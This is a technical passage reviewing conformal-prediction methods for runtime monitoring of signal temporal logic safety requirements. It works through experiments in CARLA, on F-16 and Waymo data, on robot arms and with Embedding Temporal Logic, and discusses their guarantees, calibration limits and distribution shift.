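$$\frac{\delta}{H} \ge \frac{1}{n+1}.$$

With the CARLA study's 200 calibration runs, $\delta/H$ must be at least 1/201, so $\delta = 0.05$ limits the horizon $H$ to 10 steps. At 20 steps a second, that would be half a second of driving. A horizon of 100 steps requires 1,999 runs at the same $\delta$, while the direct method requires only 19 for any horizon.

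Lindemann and colleagues tested only the direct method in CARLA, explaining that the simulator runs in real time, which makes data collection slow. They compared the direct and indirect methods on a simulated F-16 fighter aircraft, which had to stay above an altitude of 750 m for the next 200 steps, or 2 s. The indirect method needs at least 3,999 calibration runs for this task, and they had 5,680.

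In 100 test flights, neither method certified a flight that then violated the requirement. The indirect method gave lower, more cautious values, probably because of how its error bound is chosen. With $\delta/H = 0.00025$ and 5,680 scores, the position formula gives position 5,680, so the error bound at every step is the largest error in the calibration set. One unusually bad forecast can therefore widen the bound for every later flight.

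Cleaveland, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Prediction Regions for Time Series using Linear Complementarity Programming*, avoid dividing $\delta$. They give each run a single score, the largest of its weighted errors:

$$R = \max(\alpha_1 R_1, \ldots, \alpha_H R_H).$$

If $C$ is the conformal bound on this score, the error at step $t$ is at most $C/\alpha_t$, for all steps at once. The weights matter because forecasts get worse with time. If the error is typically 0.1 m at the first step and 1 m at the last, equal weights would give both steps a bound of about 1 m. A weight ten times larger for the first step reduces its bound to about 0.1 m. The method optimises the weights on a separate part of the calibration data, because choosing them on the runs used to compute $C$ would invalidate the guarantee. For pedestrian paths and F-16 altitudes, the method produced much smaller error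 bounds than dividing $\delta$ among the steps.

### Results in CARLA

The table shows the direct method's results for $\delta = 0.05$. The last column comes from the 2022 study and gives the share of 1,000 runs that met each requirement.

| Controller and requirement | Test runs in which the bound held | Test runs certified but in violation | All runs that met the requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
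| Imitation learning, $\varphi_1$ | 95 of 100 | 1 | 97.5% |
| Barrier function, $\varphi_1$ | 95 of 100 | 0 | 100% |
| Imitation learning, $\varphi_2$ | 98 of 100 | 1 | 70.3% |
| Barrier function, $\varphi_2$ | 92 of 100 | 2 | 97.4% |

The 2022 study trained four controllers, two with the full state of the car as input and two with less information. The last column is for the full-state pair, which Lindemann and colleagues almost certainly used, since the other two violated the requirements in most runs.

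The bound held in 92 of the 100 test runs, slightly below the target of 95. This shortfall is consistent with chance, since the count has a standard deviation of about 2.7 runs with 200 calibration runs and 100 test runs.

The monitor's usefulness is harder to judge. For the barrier-function controller and $\varphi_1$, there was probably no violation to detect, so a monitor that called every run safe would also have made no mistakes. For the same controller and $\varphi_2$, the share of 97.4% implies two or three violations among the 100 test runs. The monitor certified two runs that ended in violation, so it may have missed nearly all of them.

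The results for the imitation-learning controller on $\varphi_2$ are the best evidence for the method. About 30 of the 100 test runs probably violated the requirement, and the monitor certified only one of those. However, a monitor that certified no runs would have made no such mistake. Lindemann and colleagues plot the predicted and true robustness of the test runs but do not state how many runs the monitor certified, so its rate of needless warnings is unclear.

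### What the 95% applies to

The paper's theorem states that the car meets the requirement with a probability of at least $1-\delta$ if $\hat\rho$ is greater than $C$. The proof limits wrong certifications to 5% of all runs, not of certified runs, because the prediction error exceeds $C$ whenever a certified run ends in violation. Among certified runs, the limit is

$$P(\text{violation} \mid \text{certified}) \le \frac{\delta}{P(\text{certified})}.$$

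If the monitor certifies only 10% of runs, up to half of those could end in violation, and if it certifies 5% or fewer, all of them could. This is because the paper's probabilities are unconditional, as a footnote states. A passenger in a certified car is better served by the probability of a violation given certification, which engineers can estimate from test runs if they count the certified ones.

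Marginal coverage is also an average over possible calibration sets, but in practice engineers collect one set and reuse it. Lindemann and colleagues did the same, noting that collecting a new set for every test run would be impractical and is unnecessary when the set is large enough. *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* (Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) gives the distribution of the coverage from a single set. If the scores vary continuously, this is a beta distribution, with parameters 191 and 10 for 200 runs and $\delta = 0.05$. About nine sets in ten then have a coverage between 92% and 97%. An unlucky team could install a monitor whose bound holds on only 92% of drives, though more calibration runs would make this less likely.

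A calibration-conditional guarantee addresses this risk. It ensures that, with a probability of at least $1-\beta$, the team's own calibration set provides a coverage of at least $1-\delta$. The simplest version in the 2024 survey raises the level at which the engineers read off the bound from $1-\delta$ to

$$1 - \delta + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\beta)}{2n}}.$$

With $\beta = \delta = 0.05$ and 200 runs, this value is more than 1, so the bound is infinite. The formula needs about 640 runs to give a finite bound. An exact calculation with the beta distribution needs far fewer. With 200 runs, it is enough to use the 196th smallest score instead of the 191st.

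The bound may hold less often for runs that are harder to predict than average, such as those that start 1 m off centre, and more data does not help with this. The survey explains that guaranteeing the bound for each starting situation is impossible without further assumptions, such as a finite number of situations.

The guarantee also covers only one prediction per run. Lindemann and colleagues made theirs at step 273 for the imitation-learning controller and step 190 for the other. Because the sampling times differ, these steps fall at roughly the same place in the turn. A monitor in a real car would update its prediction continually. With ten predictions during a turn, each with $\delta = 0.05$, the chance that at least one bound fails could be as high as 50%. To keep that chance to 5%, engineers could divide $\delta$ among the ten predictions or calibrate on the largest of the ten errors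 in each run.

### The assumption of exact past states

CARLA provides the exact past states that both methods require, but a real car would have to estimate its distance from the lane centre, for instance from a camera image of the lane markings.

The 2022 study gives some idea of how much this could matter. One of its other two controllers also used a barrier function but estimated the deviation from dashboard camera images. It met $\varphi_1$ in 37.7% of runs, compared with 100% for the version with exact values, and it never met $\varphi_2$. These are failures of steering rather than monitoring, and Lindemann and colleagues did not report monitor results for this controller. But a monitor that used the same camera estimates would share their errors, and could, for example, start its forecast from 0.5 m off centre when the car is really 1.5 m away.

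The direct method could account for such errors. During calibration, the engineers would compute $\hat\rho$ from the camera's estimates and $\rho$ from the true states. The score would then include both perception error and forecasting error, and the ranking argument would still hold. The bound would be larger and would apply only to drives whose camera conditions match those in the calibration runs. The indirect method would also need error bounds for the past states in its requirement, so more steps would share $\delta$. Hoxha and colleagues build on this work with a monitor that takes images as input and does not require exact states.

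### Error bounds that depend on the situation

The direct method subtracts the same $C$ from every prediction, whether the car is driving steadily or swerving. *Conformal Quantitative Predictive Monitoring of STL Requirements for Stochastic Processes* (Cairoli, Paoletti and Bortolussi, 2022) presents a monitor called QPM whose margin of error changes with the situation. A small neural network uses the current state to estimate quantiles of the future robustness, without forecasting a path. For example, if the 5% quantile is 0.2 m, 5% of the possible futures from this state have a robustness below 0.2 m.

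The 5% and 95% quantiles form an interval that should contain the true robustness in 90% of cases. Because the network may be wrong, QPM applies conformal prediction. The score is the distance by which the true robustness falls outside the interval, and it is negative if the value lies inside. The monitor moves both ends of the interval outwards by the conformal bound on this score, or inwards if that bound is negative. An interval entirely above zero means "safe". One entirely below zero means "unsafe", so QPM can predict a violation, which the direct method cannot do. If the interval includes zero, the result is uncertain.

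Cairoli and colleagues tested QPM on simulations of anaesthesia delivery, a heated tank, room heating and gene regulation, but not on vehicles. Fewer than 4% of its predictions were wrong. Its intervals were on average 34% wider than the range that contained 90% of the simulated values, and up to 170% wider for the anaesthesia system. One prediction takes microseconds on a graphics processor.

The preparation takes more work. The engineers have to simulate many futures from each starting state, which is possible in a simulator but not on a road, and train a new network for each requirement. QPM also assumes that the current state contains everything relevant to the future. For a car in traffic, the state would have to include clues about what other drivers intend to do.

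Cairoli and colleagues also tested repeated predictions by applying QPM to 20 successive states of a single run, which are not exchangeable. QPM followed the changes in robustness well, but its intervals were sometimes slightly too narrow or too wide.

### Several possible futures

Suppose a car approaches a junction where turning right is illegal. Going straight or turning left gives a clearly positive robustness, and turning right gives a clearly negative one. A single interval must cover all three futures, so it will almost certainly include zero. A forecast of one average path can also be misleading. If the car might pass an obstacle on either side, the average of the two paths goes through the obstacle. Conformal prediction would still give a valid bound, but it would probably be too wide to be useful.

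Cairoli, Bortolussi and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Predictive Monitoring for Multi-Modal Scenarios*, calculate a separate interval for each type of future, or mode. Their monitor, GenQPM, works in four steps:

1. A diffusion model, the type of neural network behind many image generators, produces many possible paths from the current state.
2. A classifier sorts the paths into modes, such as left, straight and right.
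3. The monitor computes the robustness of each path and takes the 5% and 95% quantiles within each mode.
4. It adjusts each interval with a conformal bound from calibration runs of the same mode.

The guarantee is conditional on the mode. If the car turns right, the right-turn interval contains the true robustness with at least 90% probability. This is possible because there are only a few modes and each has its own calibration data.

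Cairoli and colleagues tested GenQPM on artificial paths through a crossroads. The table compares the width of a single interval with the combined width of the separate intervals.

| Requirement | Single interval | Separate intervals | Coverage in the three modes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do not turn right | 15.4 | 7.4 | 99.7%, 95.3%, 96.0% |
| Keep a distance from another car | 10.0 | 11.9 | 93.9%, 86.6%, 89.4% |
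| Both, and keep a distance from a pedestrian | 15.0 | 8.5 | 97.3%, 92.6%, 95.6% |

Using separate intervals for each mode roughly halved the interval width when the modes had very different outcomes. It did not help with the requirement on distance from another car, because all three manoeuvres were safe and had similar values. Two of the coverage figures for that requirement are also slightly below the 90% target.

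In the third scenario, a tree hides the pedestrian part of the time. Once the car has detected the pedestrian, GenQPM keeps simulating the pedestrian's possible movements for a set period, even while the pedestrian is out of sight. This helps when detection is interrupted, but not when the software has never detected the pedestrian. Each new road user also changes the distribution of robustness values, so the monitor has to use simulated paths to update its calibration scores during the drive.

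Separate intervals are most useful when the car chooses the mode, because its planner can avoid the dangerous one. If the modes are another driver's possible actions, such as cutting in or staying in lane, the monitor can show that a cut-in would be dangerous but not how likely it is. The planner would need a separate estimate of that probability, which the conformal guarantee does not cover.

Rare modes are also a problem. In a test with an agent that moves around obstacles in a room, two of the four modes rarely occurred, and some intervals were infinitely wide. For 90% coverage, each mode needs at least nine calibration runs of its own, so a manoeuvre that occurs in 1% of drives requires about 900 recorded drives.

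## Certifying safety margins from images: a pedestrian crossing and Waymo driving data

The lane-keeping monitor in CARLA needed the car's exact past states and had to be recalibrated for each new requirement. Hoxha and colleagues avoid both restrictions with two monitors that receive only images and can evaluate a family of requirements after one round of training. Both monitors assess whether a vehicle has met a requirement over the last few time steps and do not make forecasts.

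### Two monitors for the same requirements

The requirements come from a fixed set of building blocks. Engineers choose seven predicates and five time windows, which cover the current step and the previous 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 steps. Each building block applies "always" or "eventually" to one predicate over one window, for example "the margin ahead was positive in all of the last five steps". Operators can then combine building blocks freely with "and" and "or".

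At each step, the rolling monitor estimates the seven predicate values for that step only. It stores these estimates and computes the robustness of a requirement from them. The semantic-basis monitor instead uses its neural network to estimate the robustness of every building block directly. If the margin ahead was 3, 1 and 2 m in the last three steps, the rolling monitor estimates each number in turn and takes the minimum, while the semantic-basis monitor estimates the 1 m minimum directly.

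| Monitor | Network output at each step | Values from which it computes a requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Rolling | 7 current predicate values | 7 predicates × 17 steps = 119 |
| Semantic-basis | "always" and "eventually" for each predicate and window | 2 × 7 predicates × 5 windows = 70 |

The semantic-basis monitor has the harder task. In the crossing experiment, both networks receive images of the last four steps, so for the longest window, which has 17 steps, the semantic-basis network must infer the first 13 from those images.

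Hoxha and colleagues prove that no representation with less information than these 70 values would be enough. Each building block is itself a requirement that an operator may choose, so the monitor must be able to recover its value. The proof concerns the amount of information, not the number of values. With nine windows instead of five, there would be 126 values, all of which could be computed from the rolling monitor's 119.

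The 70 values do not cover every useful requirement. Suppose that at every step the pedestrian must be far away or the vehicle must be slow, with both margins scaled to the same units:

| Step | Distance margin | Speed margin | Larger of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | −1 | 3 |
| 2 | −1 | 2 | 2 |
| Minimum | −1 | −1 | **2** |

The vehicle met this requirement with a margin of 2. The semantic-basis monitor has only the minimum and maximum of each column, which do not show whether the two low values occurred at the same step. The rolling monitor can evaluate the requirement because it keeps the steps separate. Engineers could add the requirement as a new building block, but would then have to retrain the semantic-basis network.

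### Why one calibration serves every combination

The nonconformity score for each calibration case is the largest amount by which the monitor overstates any of its values:

$$S = \max_{\ell}\; \frac{\max(0,\; \hat b_\ell - b_\ell)}{\sigma_\ell}$$

Here $\hat b_\ell$ is the monitor's estimate of the $\ell$-th true value, $b_\ell$, and $\sigma_\ell$ is a scale factor for that value. With 1,000 calibration episodes and $\delta = 0.1$, the conformal bound $C$ is the 901st smallest score. For a new episode, there is a probability of at least 90% that every true value is at least $\hat b_\ell - C\sigma_\ell$. These lower bounds hold together because $C$ limits the largest error.

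The bounds carry over to any "and/or" combination, however many parts it has. "And" takes the minimum and "or" takes the maximum. Both operations are monotone, so they preserve lower bounds, and neither amplifies an error, as in the earlier example with four gaps. Suppose the monitor estimates two building blocks at 1.8 and 0.9, each with an error bound of 0.5. The true values are then at least 1.3 and 0.4, so "and" is at least 0.4 and "or" is at least 1.3.

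If engineers instead divided $\delta$ among the 70 values, the error bound for each would be its largest calibration error.

The published results use a slightly different calculation. Hoxha and colleagues recompute the score for each requirement, using only the values it depends on. They can do this from stored calibration errors, without new data or training. The resulting error bound is smaller or equal, but the 90% guarantee then applies to each requirement separately. The paper doesn't report the larger bound that covers all requirements together, so it is unclear how much less could be certified with that stronger guarantee.

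The two monitors also calibrate different errors. For a 17-step window, the rolling monitor's bound must cover the worst of 17 errors. If each estimate independently had a 2% chance of being more than 1 m too high, 29% of windows would contain at least one such error. The bound has to cover all of these errors, even though many don't affect the minimum. For example, overstating a 20 m gap by 2 m does not change a minimum of 3 m. The semantic-basis monitor needs to cover only the error in the minimum.

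### A robot at a pedestrian crossing

In the first experiment, a simulated robot crosses a junction while three pedestrians approach. The monitor receives 64×64-pixel overhead images, some with artificial fog, noise or compression. The predicates cover the robot's clearance to pedestrians (overall and by direction), the margin in front of it, its speed, and whether it has reached its goal. Hoxha and colleagues used 5,000 episodes for training, 1,000 for calibration and 500 for testing.

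The table shows the error bound and the share of time steps that each monitor certified as safe, with $\delta = 0.1$. The requirement is that the margin in front of the robot stays positive throughout the window. The last column shows results for a comparison method that gives each stored predicate value its own error bound and divides $\delta$ among these bounds.

| Window | Semantic-basis | Rolling | Separate bounds |
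|---|---|---|---|
| 2 steps | 0.33; 98.9% | 0.21; 98.6% | 1.36; 86.7% |
| 5 steps | 0.39; 96.7% | 0.38; 95.8% | 3.76; 55.9% |
| 17 steps | 0.56; 87.4% | 2.25; 60.0% | 6.68; 36.2% |

For the shortest window, the rolling monitor has a smaller error bound than the semantic-basis monitor because its network has an easier task. For the longest window (the current step and the 16 before it), the rolling monitor's bound is four times as large as the semantic-basis monitor's. The robot met the requirement in almost every step, so withholding certification was needlessly cautious in nearly all the uncertified steps.

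The semantic-basis monitor did less well on the few steps that violated the 17-step requirement, certifying roughly half of them, or more, as safe. The published share of safe steps rounds to 100%, so at most 0.5% of steps were violations. Of the monitor's "safe" verdicts, 0.3% were wrong, which is about 0.26% of all steps. This does not contradict the 90% guarantee, because violations were so rare that the monitor could have missed every one and still met it.

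### Waymo driving scenes

The second experiment uses the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a collection of traffic recordings published by the robotaxi company Waymo. Each scene has 88 time steps and lasts 8.8 s. Hoxha and colleagues trained the monitors on 50,000 scenes, calibrated them on 1,066 and tested them on 567.

Three of the predicates concern the clearance in front of the car, to its left and to its right. The paper labels three others $s$, $\tau$ and $h$, which probably stand for speed, time to collision and headway. The window is five steps in every row except the first three.

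| Requirement | Steps truly safe | Semantic-basis: error bound; certified | Rolling: error bound; certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front clearance, 2 steps | 100% | 0.81; 98.1% | 0.91; 98.1% |
| Front clearance, 5 steps | 100% | 0.82; 96.9% | 1.64; 91.0% |
| Front clearance, 17 steps | 100% | 1.91; 85.5% | 2.94; 74.4% |
| Front, left and right clearance | 100% | 1.59; 76.8% | 2.29; 68.4% |
| $s$ | 96% | 2.11; 85.0% | 2.25; 71.9% |
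| $\tau$ | 62% | 1.92; 32.6% | 2.03; 16.3% |
| $h$ | 40% | 3.88; 21.2% | 4.93; 14.1% |
| $s$, $\tau$ and $h$ together | 34% | 4.48; 2.6% | 5.31; 0.2% |

The bounds held in more than 90% of cases for every requirement, as guaranteed. The semantic-basis monitor had the smaller error bound throughout. Hoxha and colleagues suggest that, on this data, its task was not much harder to learn than the rolling monitor's.

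They also report no false certifications for the combined clearance requirement, which they describe as a lane-change rule, but there were almost no violations to certify by mistake (second column). The requirements that cars often violated are more informative. For $s$, the semantic-basis monitor certified 31.9% of violating steps as safe, compared with 10.4% for the rolling monitor. For $\tau$, it certified 7.4%, compared with 1.4%. The semantic-basis monitor's smaller error bound therefore allowed more correct certifications but also more dangerous ones.

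The last row shows the opposite problem. The cars met all three requirements in about a third of the steps, but the monitors certified almost none of those steps. A driving system that treated every "uncertain" verdict as an alarm would respond nearly all the time.

### One random moment or a whole episode

All the results so far use a random-time guarantee. Hoxha and colleagues pick one random time step from each calibration episode and use the error at that step as the score. The resulting bound holds with 90% probability at one random step of a new episode, so on average it could fail at up to a tenth of the steps. The failures could be spread evenly over all episodes or concentrated in a few difficult ones.

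An episode-level guarantee, which uses the largest error in each episode as the score, covers all steps at once. This is closer to what a continuously running monitor needs, but it certifies far fewer steps:

| Requirement | Monitor | Random time: error bound; certified | Whole episode: error bound; certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crossing, front margin, 17 steps | Semantic-basis | 0.56; 87.4% | 5.61; 36.5% |
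| | Rolling | 2.25; 60.0% | 6.67; 36.2% |
| Waymo, front clearance, 17 steps | Semantic-basis | 1.91; 85.5% | 8.78; 40.7% |
| | Rolling | 2.94; 74.4% | 4.27; 65.5% |
| Waymo, $\tau$, 5 steps | Semantic-basis | 1.92; 32.6% | 5.00; 4.3% |
| | Rolling | 2.03; 16.3% | 4.15; 3.0% |

At the crossing, the semantic-basis monitor's error bound increased tenfold. This suggests that its estimates were usually good but that many episodes contained at least one very bad estimate. No certification under the episode-level guarantee was wrong.

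The rolling monitor's episode-level bound for the front margin is 6.67 for all three window lengths at the crossing and 4.27 for every window length on the Waymo data. The score already includes the worst error of the whole episode, so a longer window does not increase the bound. For this reason, the rolling monitor does better than the semantic-basis monitor on Waymo's front clearance. At the crossing, the semantic-basis monitor still has slightly smaller bounds and certifies slightly more steps in the published figures, although Hoxha and colleagues write that the rolling monitor regains the advantage in both experiments.

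An episode in the Waymo data also lasts only 8.8 s, and a half-hour drive contains about 200 stretches of that length. With $\delta = 0.1$ for each, the bound could fail in 20 of them on average without violating the guarantee. Engineers who want 90% assurance for the whole drive would have to calibrate on whole drives, where the largest error would probably be larger than in an 8.8 s episode.

### How the Waymo images were made

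The images in the Waymo experiment are overhead views of 64×64 pixels, which Hoxha and colleagues drew from the recorded positions of the road users rather than taking from cameras. If the 30 m viewport in their example is the full width of the image, each pixel covers about half a metre. The true predicate values come from the same recorded positions. The experiment therefore tests whether a network can read distances and speeds from a simple map of the traffic, but not whether a car's sensors would have detected every vehicle shown on it.

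A vehicle missing from the recorded tracks would be absent from both the image and the true values, so the monitor's output would still count as correct. Glare, rain on the lens, missed pedestrians and confused track identities also don't affect the results unless they affected the original recording. The simulated fog at the crossing comes closer to testing a camera, but the view is from overhead, so the test doesn't cover cases where a van hides a pedestrian from a car.

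The tracks themselves come from lidar. Ettinger, Cheng and colleagues (2021), in *Large Scale Interactive Motion Forecasting for Autonomous Driving*, describe how Waymo produced them after the drives, on computers with far more time and processing power than a car has:

1. A neural network detects objects in each lidar frame.
2. A tracker links the detections of each object across frames.
3. A second network examines all the lidar points for that object and corrects its box in every frame.

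In the third step of *Offboard 3D Object Detection from Point Cloud Sequences* (Qi, Zhou and colleagues, 2021), the network merges the points from all frames of a stationary object, such as a parked car, and fits a single box, which prevents the box from jittering. For a moving object, it refines each box using the frames before and after it.

The position of a car at a given moment therefore depends partly on lidar data recorded later. The monitors of Hoxha and colleagues use only past images, but each image contains some information from later moments, so a car on the road could not produce the same images in real time.

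Ettinger and colleagues chose this method to spare researchers the noise of a car's own perception software. On five recordings that people had also labelled, its position errors were similar to those of human labellers and much smaller than those of a standard onboard detector. That accuracy is useful for studying how drivers interact, but it means the data lack many of the errors that a vision-based monitor would have to handle.

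The comparison with human labels covered only boxes that contained at least one lidar point, so it gives little information about fully hidden objects. Zhang, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Can the Waymo Open Motion Dataset Support Realistic Behavioral Modeling?*, also criticise the lack of published error figures for the motion dataset. They compared the dataset with helicopter video of driverless taxis in Phoenix and found that the dataset contained too few short gaps and abrupt decelerations. For example, when queues moved off at green lights in Phoenix, driverless taxis followed human drivers with gaps of about 2 s, shorter than any such gap in the Waymo data. There were only seven of these Phoenix observations, but the braking data showed a similar pattern, with five of 38 Phoenix stops very unlikely under a model fitted to the Waymo data.

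Smoothing may have caused some of these differences. But the Phoenix video is from 2023 and the Waymo recordings were made before 2021 in several cities, so changes in software and traffic may also be responsible. Zhang and colleagues do not try to separate the causes. In either case, the data may contain too few sudden manoeuvres to calibrate a monitor for the situations where its estimates matter most.

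### Calibration and test scenes from the same source

Hoxha and colleagues drew the calibration and test scenes at random from the dataset's interactive validation set, so exchangeability is a reasonable assumption, and the observed coverage is consistent with it. But the test could hardly have revealed a distribution shift, because both sets contain the same cities, years and types of scene. The paper refers to robust conformal prediction for handling differences between regions or weather conditions, but the experiment does not use it. That method widens the error bound to allow for a limited shift.

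Some calibration and test scenes may overlap. Waymo cut 20-second recordings into 9-second windows "with varying overlap", according to its description of the format. Hoxha and colleagues do not say whether they kept all windows from a recording in the same set. If they split them between calibration and testing, the results could look better than they would on entirely new drives. A stricter test would calibrate on some cities and test on another.

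Ettinger and colleagues chose the scenes by searching a much larger collection for interactions such as merges, lane changes and unprotected turns, so the scenes are not a sample of ordinary driving either. In the interactive validation set, 77.5% of scenes feature two interacting vehicles, 14.9% a vehicle and a pedestrian, and 7.6% a vehicle and a cyclist. A 90% guarantee for this mixture may not hold for pedestrian encounters alone.

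The motion dataset could not support a full test with camera images because it contains no raw camera frames, only numerical representations that a neural network computed from them, and only for the first second of each window. Waymo's separate Perception Dataset contains camera images and labelled objects. Engineers could use it to test a monitor like this one, but its 2,030 recordings of 20 s each would provide far less training data.

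*How Safe Will I Be Given What I Saw?* (Mao, Umasudhan and Ruchkin, 2025) tested safety predictions on real camera images, using small camera-driven racing cars called Donkey Cars. From recent images, the system estimates the probability that a car will stay on the track. Engineers can check this probability against how often the car stays on the track, but it does not give the safety margin in metres. Mao and colleagues also had to adapt part of the system to new images during operation, because a safety classifier trained beforehand becomes unreliable when conditions change.

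### Embedding Temporal Logic

The semantic-basis monitor still needs predicates such as clearance and speed, along with their true values during training. Embedding Temporal Logic (ETL) instead lets engineers define a predicate with example images. A pretrained neural network converts each image into an embedding, and similar scenes tend to have similar embeddings. A predicate is true when the current image's embedding is close enough to that of an example.

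*Pretrained Embeddings as a Behavior Specification Mechanism* (Kapoor, Hammer and colleagues, 2025) introduced ETL for planning. Their robot used a learned model to predict the results of possible actions and chose the sequence that best satisfied a formula. That version had no statistical guarantee. In 2026, Kapoor turned ETL into a runtime monitor and added conformal calibration.

The robustness of a predicate is the distance threshold $\epsilon$ minus the distance to the nearest example. Suppose the example images show a robot gripper that is not holding an object, and $\epsilon$ is 0.409:

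| Frame | Distance to nearest example | Robustness |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.327 | 0.082 |
| 13 | 0.374 | 0.035 |
| 14 | 0.403 | 0.006 |
| 15 | 0.427 | −0.018 |

The requirement "the gripper never holds the object" has a robustness of −0.018, which is consistent with frame 15, where the gripper has grasped the object. The temporal arithmetic is the same as in STL, but the robustness value has no physical unit, so an operator cannot infer from a margin of 0.035 how far the gripper is from the object.

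Kapoor chooses the threshold either by maximising the F1 score on labelled calibration data or by using conformal prediction. With the conformal method, each calibration recording's score is the largest distance among the frames in which the predicate is actually true, and the threshold is the usual conformal quantile of these scores. With $\delta = 0.1$, the monitor has at least a 90% probability of recognising every frame in a new recording where the predicate is true.

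The guarantee does not limit false reports, where the predicate is reported as true when it is actually false. A threshold so large that the predicate was always reported as true would satisfy the guarantee. Whether this is dangerous depends on the predicate. For "a pedestrian is close", the guarantee limits missed pedestrians, and false reports cause only needless alarms. For "the road is clear", it limits needless alarms, but a false report could lead the car to drive into an obstacle. Hoxha and colleagues' lower bound, by contrast, always limits overstatement of the safety margin.

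The conformal guarantee also covers only one predicate at a time. A formula with five predicates would need either a smaller $\delta$ for each or a joint calibration. Like the other conformal guarantees, this one assumes exchangeability.

Kapoor tested ETL on a simple simulated vehicle and on several robot-arm tasks. For a goal that the vehicle had to reach, the conformal threshold raised the share of true frames detected from 83% to 93%, but lowered the share of correct reports from 87% to 79%. In a simulated task in which an arm grasps an object and places it elsewhere, the monitor identified the correct order of the two actions in all 24 test runs. But in this task it detected fewer true frames with the conformal threshold than with the F1 threshold, at 88.3% instead of 99.9% for grasping and 91.6% instead of 100% for placing.

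Across three simulated environments, ETL with the F1 threshold averaged an F1 score of 0.817, compared with 0.790 and 0.751 for two other methods based on embeddings. With the conformal threshold, it scored 0.789. No method scored above 0.6 on the hardest task, sorting coloured blocks.

The real-world test used recordings from DROID, a large dataset of robot arms at work. ETL averaged an F1 score of 0.813 on five tasks with several phases, compared with 0.390 for Qwen2-VL, a model that answers questions about images. ETL found the correct order of the phases in four of the five tasks and Qwen2-VL in two. ETL had an advantage because its encoder was trained on DROID.

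A further test on 15 DROID recordings shows what can happen without a limit on false reports. The monitor had to detect the frames in which the gripper had released an object. It found all of them, but only 16.2% of its reports were correct, because an open gripper looks much the same before a grasp as after a release. The monitor still scored 100% for detecting that a release followed a grasp, but all the recordings had been chosen because they contained that sequence, so a monitor that always reported it would have scored the same.

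## Correcting the guarantee for distribution shift: aircraft and robot-arm experiments

Hoxha and colleagues took their calibration and test scenes from the same Waymo data, so they did not test their guarantee under changed conditions. In *Robust Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification under Distribution Shift*, Zhao, Hoxha and colleagues (2023) adapt the predictive monitor of Lindemann and colleagues to runs that differ from the calibration runs. They enlarge the error bound by an amount that depends on how large the difference may be. They test the monitor on a simulated F-16 fighter aircraft and a simulated robot arm rather than cars, and in both cases it receives the exact state up to the present.

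### Total variation distance

The correction needs a number for the size of the shift. Zhao and colleagues use the total variation distance, which for two probability densities $p$ and $q$ is

$$TV = \frac{1}{2}\int |p(x) - q(x)|\,dx.$$

It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap at all. Suppose a detector overstates the gap to the vehicle ahead as follows:

| Error | Calibration drives | Deployment drives | Difference |
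|---|---|---|---|
| below 1 m | 70% | 65% | 5 points |
| 1 to 2.5 m | 20% | 19% | 1 point |
| above 2.5 m | 10% | 16% | 6 points |

If the distribution of errors within each row stays the same, the distance is half of 5 + 1 + 6 percentage points, or 0.06. This is also the largest change in the probability of any event, which here is the 6-point rise in the probability of an error above 2.5 m.

Now assume that the distance is at most some number $\epsilon$. For any error bound $C$, it follows that

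$$P_{\text{deployment}}(\text{error} > C) \le P_{\text{calibration}}(\text{error} > C) + \epsilon.$$

To keep the left side at or below the failure probability $\delta$, engineers choose a bound that a calibration error exceeds with a probability of at most $\delta - \epsilon$. With $n$ calibration scores, this is the score at position

$$\lceil (n+1)(1-\delta+\epsilon) \rceil.$$

This method is called robust conformal prediction. In the table, 2.5 m is the right bound for $\delta = 0.1$ without a shift. With $\epsilon = 0.06$, the engineers need a larger bound that only 4% of the calibration errors exceed. The paper's general version allows other measures of distance and requires solving a small optimisation problem, but for total variation it reduces to this formula.

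### The aircraft

The aircraft must stay at or above 60 feet (18 m) for 106 time steps. Zhao and colleagues took a single flight from a simulator and added random noise to the height at every step, with a standard deviation of 3 feet in the calibration runs and 3.5 feet in the test runs. At step 100, a neural network forecasts the next five heights, and each run's nonconformity score is defined as in the direct method for lane keeping. They set $\delta = 0.2$ and estimated the distance between the calibration and test score distributions at 0.142.

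| | Without correction | With correction |
|---|---|---|
| Position among 2,000 scores | 2,001 × 0.8, rounded up: 1,601 | 2,001 × 0.942, rounded up: 1,885 |
| Calibration errors ranked above the bound | 399 | 115 |
| Coverage guaranteed after the shift | 65.8% | 80% |
| Coverage in the tests | below the 80% target | target reached |

The last row summarises 50 repetitions, each with 2,000 calibration runs and 100 test runs. Zhao and colleagues published the coverage as histograms, without averages, so the size of the shortfall is unclear. Two indirect methods reached 80% even without the correction because they are more conservative.

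This is an easy kind of shift. The noise at each step is independent of earlier noise, so the network cannot predict it, and a higher noise level only makes the same kind of error larger. On a road, a shift can also produce new kinds of error, such as missed vehicles.

The measured shift depends heavily on which distributions the engineers compare. The distance between the two noise distributions is about 0.07 for the height at a single step but about 0.74 for complete flights, because 106 noisy values together are usually enough to identify the noise level. An $\epsilon$ of 0.74 would be useless at $\delta = 0.2$. The correction works here only because it needs a limit on the shift in the scores, which is much smaller.

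### The limit at $\epsilon = \delta$

As $\epsilon$ approaches $\delta$, the position in the formula moves towards the end of the list and the method needs more and more data. For $\delta = 0.2$:

| Assumed shift $\epsilon$ | Position among 2,000 scores | Fewest calibration runs for a finite bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,601 | 4 |
| 0.1 | 1,801 | 9 |
| 0.142 | 1,885 | 17 |
| 0.19 | 1,981 | 99 |
| 0.199 | 1,999 | 999 |
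| 0.2 or more | none | no number is enough |

More calibration data cannot remove the limit in the last row. A total variation distance of 0.2 allows a fifth of deployment cases to be of a type that never occurs in calibration. The calibration data contain no information about whether the errors in these cases could be 40 m or 400 m, so any finite bound might fail in all of them, which would already use up the permitted 20%.

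The limit on $\epsilon$ is strict for the small failure probabilities that safety usually requires. A 99% guarantee requires $\epsilon$ to be below 0.01, so the deployment conditions would have to be almost identical to the calibration conditions. Dividing $\delta$ among $H$ future steps, as in the original indirect method, would lower the limit to $\delta/H$, which is 0.04 for the aircraft's five steps and $\delta = 0.2$. Zhao and colleagues avoid this division by using a single score per run, much as Cleaveland and colleagues do.

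### The robot arm

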